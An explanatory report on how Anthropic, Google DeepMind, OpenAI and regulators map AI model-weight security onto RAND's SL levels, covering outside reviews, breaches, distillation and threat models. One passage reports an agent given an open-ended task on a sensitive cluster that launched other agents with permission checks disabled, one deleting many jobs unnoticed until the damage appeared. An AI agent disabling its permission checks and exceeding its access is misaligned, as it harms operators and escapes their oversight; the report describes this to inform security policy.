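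Under version 2.1, a similar finding would have required at least ASL-4 security, unless Anthropic used its exception for cases where competitors are less careful. The two versions' definitions differ in detail, but both concern a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Under version 3.4, the finding triggers Anthropic's plans for security research and monitoring. The company's advice to the industry, roughly SL4, now applies to its own situation, but it hasn't committed to following that advice unilaterally.

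Anthropic has committed to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must be able to argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it must match their protections. Both conditions depend on what happens inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold.

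Anthropic sets out its plans for stronger security in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the goals public targets and "not hard commitments". One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects into unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers. By 2 April 2026 the company had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Launching research is much easier than protecting a model, so meeting the original goal is little evidence of how close Anthropic is to SL4. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also lists an automated system for finding jailbreaks as completed in October, but that system tests safeguards against misuse rather than theft.

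### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has tied its policy to RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly at SL2 for models that give dangerous help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

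Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree on roughly SL4 for automated research, but they differ on models that help less expert people with weapons. For those models, Anthropic chose a standard that roughly matches SL3 against outsiders, while Google DeepMind chose SL2. Google DeepMind also said in 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

OpenAI doesn't use RAND's levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It sets its own "High" security standard for models that reach its "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It hadn't yet written a standard for "Critical" capabilities, and promised to halt further development until it had. But it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Because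 OpenAI doesn't tie its "High" standard to a RAND level or an attacker tier, outsiders have difficulty telling which attackers the standard should stop.

All three companies therefore allowed themselves to do less if their competitors do less. In 2026, Anthropic only made this condition more prominent.

### Europe and the United States

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A March 2025 draft asked developers of the riskiest models to meet at least RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent. The final version, from July 2025, doesn't name a RAND level. Instead, each developer defines its own security goal by stating which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders.

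This keeps RAND's idea of defining security by the attacker but drops the common scale. As Anthropic's footnote shows, two companies can both promise to stop "insiders" and mean very different people. However, the code doesn't let a developer leave insiders out altogether.

California and New York laws require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses such legal duties in separate compliance documents and keeps the RSP voluntary, so including the SL4 recommendation in the RSP doesn't make it a legal duty.

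In the United States, federal work on standards has concentrated on data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation found that developers must currently either treat AI sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. The common standards don't define model weights, or the copies saved during training, as critical data. Anthropic's ASL-3 draws on several of these standards, so the company had to fill such gaps itself.

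In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes many of these standards, released a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. NIST recommends that operators check every user and device continuously, give each only the access it needs, and consider confidential computing. It also warns that when sites train a model together over public networks, attackers could intercept the traffic between them.

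The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative. The draft therefore omits much of what separates SL4 from SL3, since most of the attacks that RAND considers feasible only for states involve buildings, hardware or people. A site could follow the whole draft and still be vulnerable to a spy who gets a job there.

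NIST accepted comments on the draft guidance until 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein expects that the final version may enter federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. If it does, it could bind more data centres than any AI company's safety policy does.

RAND's scale has also come up in this process. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held on 22 and 23 July lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND, "RAND SL3 Standard", and one by Lisa Thiergart on the SL5 Task Force's draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's own AI centre, presented a separate framework for a data centre security standard. The title of Aguirre's talk suggests that RAND wants to turn SL3 from guidance into a standard that companies can formally meet. Presenting a standard at a workshop doesn't mean that NIST has adopted it.

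### From guidance to threshold

RAND offered its benchmarks only as guidance, but when a policy names a level such as SL4, anyone can read the measures RAND listed for it. That is harder with Anthropic's own ASL-4, which the company never fully defined. Using RAND's levels also lets readers compare Anthropic's recommendation with Google DeepMind's.

A company can claim to meet a level either by implementing RAND's list of measures or by arguing that its system would stop the matching attackers. A company that followed the entire 2024 list might fail against attackers who use the AI of 2026, while one with a different design might stop them without following the list. The phrase "roughly in line with RAND SL4" doesn't specify which test applies or who decides. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in the RSP that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment and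 mitigation. It would prefer third parties to judge, but no such arrangement yet covers the industry.

Policies also blur the difference between states' standard operations and their top-priority ones. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries, but RAND matches SL4 only to standard operations and reserves SL5 for top priorities. Anthropic recommends that developers of automated researchers show that theft of the weights won't help even groups backed by "top-tier states", then suggests that roughly SL4 would probably be enough. If such a model became a top intelligence target, it would need SL5 on RAND's scale. Anthropic partly allows for this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime.

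A threshold also doesn't specify when a company has to start building towards the level it requires. Secure facilities and specialised chips take years to prepare, but Anthropic met its threshold for automated research about eighteen months after activating ASL-3. A company that starts work on SL4 only when a model reaches the threshold will have to run that model with weaker protection for years, or stop using it.

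## How secure are the leading companies on this scale?

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the story. If the rating is right, both companies can probably keep out criminals but not a skilled team working for a government. Anthropic would also be at least one level below what it recommends to the industry for models that automate AI research.

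The public knows little about the reviews. Faisal doesn't describe the method or give separate results for the two companies. Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the reviews and says RAND conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

### The critics

Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 is well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Her second claim is much easier to support. RAND designed SL3 to stop attackers up to OC3, so even a company that fully met SL3 would have no assurance against a state. Her first claim is harder to support because it depends on what security the companies have actually built.

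Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information to improve their security. Mehta adds that this could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, since companies can't easily prepare for techniques that only intelligence agencies know about.

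Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), sees a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The companies' own warnings support her claim about risk, because a developer that expects its models to speed up AI research dramatically can't easily claim that ordinary protection is enough for them. Her claim about spending would be stronger with figures.

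Faisal notes that two days before the story came out, the NSA had warned that AI companies had made unpublished findings that could weaken encryption, which it called a "significant threat". US authorities don't consider the threat immediate or widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Still, such findings give spies a second reason to break in, and the limits on outgoing data that slow the theft of weights do little to protect the findings. At RAND's suggested SL4 limit for a one-terabyte model, about 1.6 kilobytes per second, a spy could send out a one-megabyte research paper in about ten minutes.

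### How far to trust an outside rating

Anthropic's objection is fair if the question is exactly where a company stands on the scale. RAND's benchmarks include things an outsider can't see, such as whether each layer of defence holds when testers attack it separately. A reviewer without access could miss weaknesses as well as defences that a company doesn't publicize, like the fake weights Anthropic planned to use as bait.

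An outsider without access to a company's systems can more easily show that the company is below SL3 than that it has reached SL3. One well-documented gap is enough to rule SL3 out, and the company may have published that gap itself. To confirm SL3, a reviewer has to check the whole system, because a thief needs only one gap.

Full access to a company's systems doesn't guarantee a correct assessment either. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors, whose workers rate and correct model answers, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) estimates that this traffic comprised 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later conceded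 that its February risk assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap had nothing to do with theft, and Anthropic's retrospective review found no evidence of concerning misuse.

Other outside assessments are consistent with the December rating. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier AI companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, but it may rest on much the same public evidence, so it only weakly confirms that rating. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an earlier study, which warned that thieves could steal models from the top existing AI data centres and probably from those under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project. Edouard Harris, one of the study's authors, feared that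 dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary standard. If Harris is right, the companies can't reach SL4 just by hiring more security staff.

### What Anthropic says about itself

The best public evidence that Anthropic falls short of SL3 is its own February *Risk Report* (2026). In it, the company says its security programme protects the weights against most non-state attackers. It excludes states that use new chains of zero-days, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who can get access to the weights. Defending against these attackers, it writes, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

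When Anthropic narrowed its policy in May 2025, it changed only what it promised, and its actual defences could have been better than that. The February sentence describes what it has achieved. SL3 should stop insiders with significant access, so by its own account Anthropic doesn't fully meet the definition. However, Anthropic was not answering a question about RAND's scale. It also put insiders and states in the same sentence, though it may be much closer to stopping a lone engineer than a foreign intelligence service.

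The February report lists ten notable security controls. They compare with RAND's benchmark as follows:

| RAND's SL3 benchmark | Anthropic's February 2026 list |
|---|---|
| If staff run their own code on the weights, very little data can leave the machine | Limits on transfer rates, with no figure |
| Even authorised staff can't read the weights directly | A second employee must approve access to the weights |
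| Two independent layers of defence | Layered controls, with no claim that any layer would hold alone |
| Weights only on servers (from SL2) | Technical blocks on writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter |
| Permanent log of every sensitive interaction (from SL2) | Central logs with automatic detection of anomalies |

Most of the other controls make stolen passwords less useful. Employees log in with hardware keys on company-approved devices that run only approved software. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

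An engineer who decides to steal the weights already has the key, the device and the right location. The main remaining obstacles are the second approver, the limits on transfer rates and the monitoring. These are real defences, but an outsider would face more. RAND's SL3 adds a stronger defence by preventing even approved staff from reading the weights.

Excluding insiders also weakens Anthropic's protection against criminals. The February report sorts attacks into six main categories: compromised employee devices, supply chains, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more access than one should have) and data exfiltration. RAND's categories include human intelligence, such as bribery. RAND's experts gave crime syndicates a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights of an average technology company through bribes. Anthropic's standard covers a crime syndicate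 that hacks its way in, but not one that pays an engineer with access, because that engineer would be a sophisticated insider, whom the standard excludes.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's second, again puts sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day chains out of scope. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, is currently secure against these attackers. Faisal notes that Anthropic also said it was investing heavily to reach that level of security. Anthropic presumably can't inspect its competitors' systems, so its statement about them is also an outside rating.

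The August report gives three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder. New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. And as Anthropic closes other ways of accessing a model's capabilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. A company could therefore fall to a lower level on RAND's scale without removing any controls, because attackers improved.

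The public version of the February list marks one redaction, in the entry on two-person approval. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The extra redactions don't necessarily mean that the defences got worse, because Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among the policy changes between the two reports. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is also sensible. But the public can't tell from the list how well the controls work, and Anthropic can't expect critics to simply trust them.

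One incident in the August report, involving AI agents with an insider's access, shows why the gap on insiders matters. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's AI use nor monitored it automatically. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs but didn't steal anything. Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this bypass of permission checks, though monitoring still doesn't cover all use on sensitive clusters.

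*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Rosen and argues that the company probably misses even its own ASL-3 standard. That standard covers organised cybercrime and corporate espionage teams, so a company that couldn't stop them would be well below SL3. Anthropic's own admissions concern only attackers that ASL-3 leaves out.

There is much less public evidence about OpenAI's security than about Anthropic's, so OpenAI's rating depends more on the unpublished reviews.

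### What the known attempts show

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. The team was far smaller than the ten experienced professionals in RAND's OC3 tier. However, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, which companies use to fix flaws before a thief finds them. An attacker who enters one part of a company's systems should also face further defences before they can copy the weights. The case shows that a small team with AI can get past the first defences at a leading company.

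In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. That information can help a rival even if the weights are safe.

The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, looking for an unreleased Claude model, failed to get it. This is mildly reassuring, but the attack was a weak test of SL3. Four days split evenly across thirty companies is about three hours each. Anthropic probably got more than that, because AI agents can work on many targets at once and this attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the Claude model. But RAND's OC3 attackers spend months on one victim, so a company that withstands a few days of attack could still be at SL2.

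The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, are closer to the threat that SL3 addresses, because they started with some access. They worked for data-labelling vendors and exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says the contractors did not access any weights or customer data.

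The contractors could use the model but not copy it, and Anthropic could cut them off by closing the route. If they had taken the weights, a 90-minute response would have been too late. The quick response is also less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, and its own monitoring had not flagged it in the weeks before.

### Copying a model without its weights

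A competitor can copy much of what a model does without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights and may be weaker than the original, but it acquires some of the same abilities. The security levels protect the weights, which distillation doesn't require, so a competitor could copy abilities even from a model whose weights were kept in an SL5 facility, provided that the company sold access to the model's answers.

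Anthropic says it has identified distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that all seven targeted generally available models, not Mythos. Anthropic accuses one of them, Moonshot AI, of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as those of its own model, Kimi. This would give Moonshot real questions paired with Claude's answers. The White House has also claimed that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in accusing them, but it can also see the traffic on its own service.

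Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which looks like ordinary use, so a company has to link the accounts to notice the campaign. Limits on outgoing bandwidth don't help, because the model's answers are the product the company sells.

Anthropic defends against distillation by revealing less of how a model reaches its results, though distillers still get the results themselves. It shows users only a summary of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and rewrites much of the text the main model writes between tool calls.

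Anthropic tested these measures by training base models on transcripts from its own service. The measures clearly reduced how much the models gained in coding and cyberattack tests, but results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get round them.

The distillation campaigns suggest that some Chinese companies badly want Claude's abilities, which makes an attempt to steal the weights more plausible. But a company that can get most of what it wants through fake accounts has less reason to risk a break-in. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this may change if its defences against distillation improve. Mythos is already a more tempting target for theft, because Anthropic restricts it to selected organisations and outsiders have much less opportunity to distil it.

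### Why no known theft proves little

No confirmed theft of a leading company's weights was public as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence of security, because most of the advanced state attacks that RAND's experts knew of had stayed secret.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If nine in ten such thefts become public, hearing of none should reduce that estimate to about 4%. If only one in ten becomes public, it should fall only to about 28%:

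(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

The starting figure of 30% is only an illustration, but if most thefts stay secret, the lack of reported thefts is equally weak evidence whatever the starting figure.

Theft of weights is also harder to notice than most thefts, because the owner still has the original. Anthropic discovered the contractors through a tip and the runaway agents through the damage they did. A state that copied a model, kept quiet and ran it only on its own computers might produce neither a tip nor visible damage.
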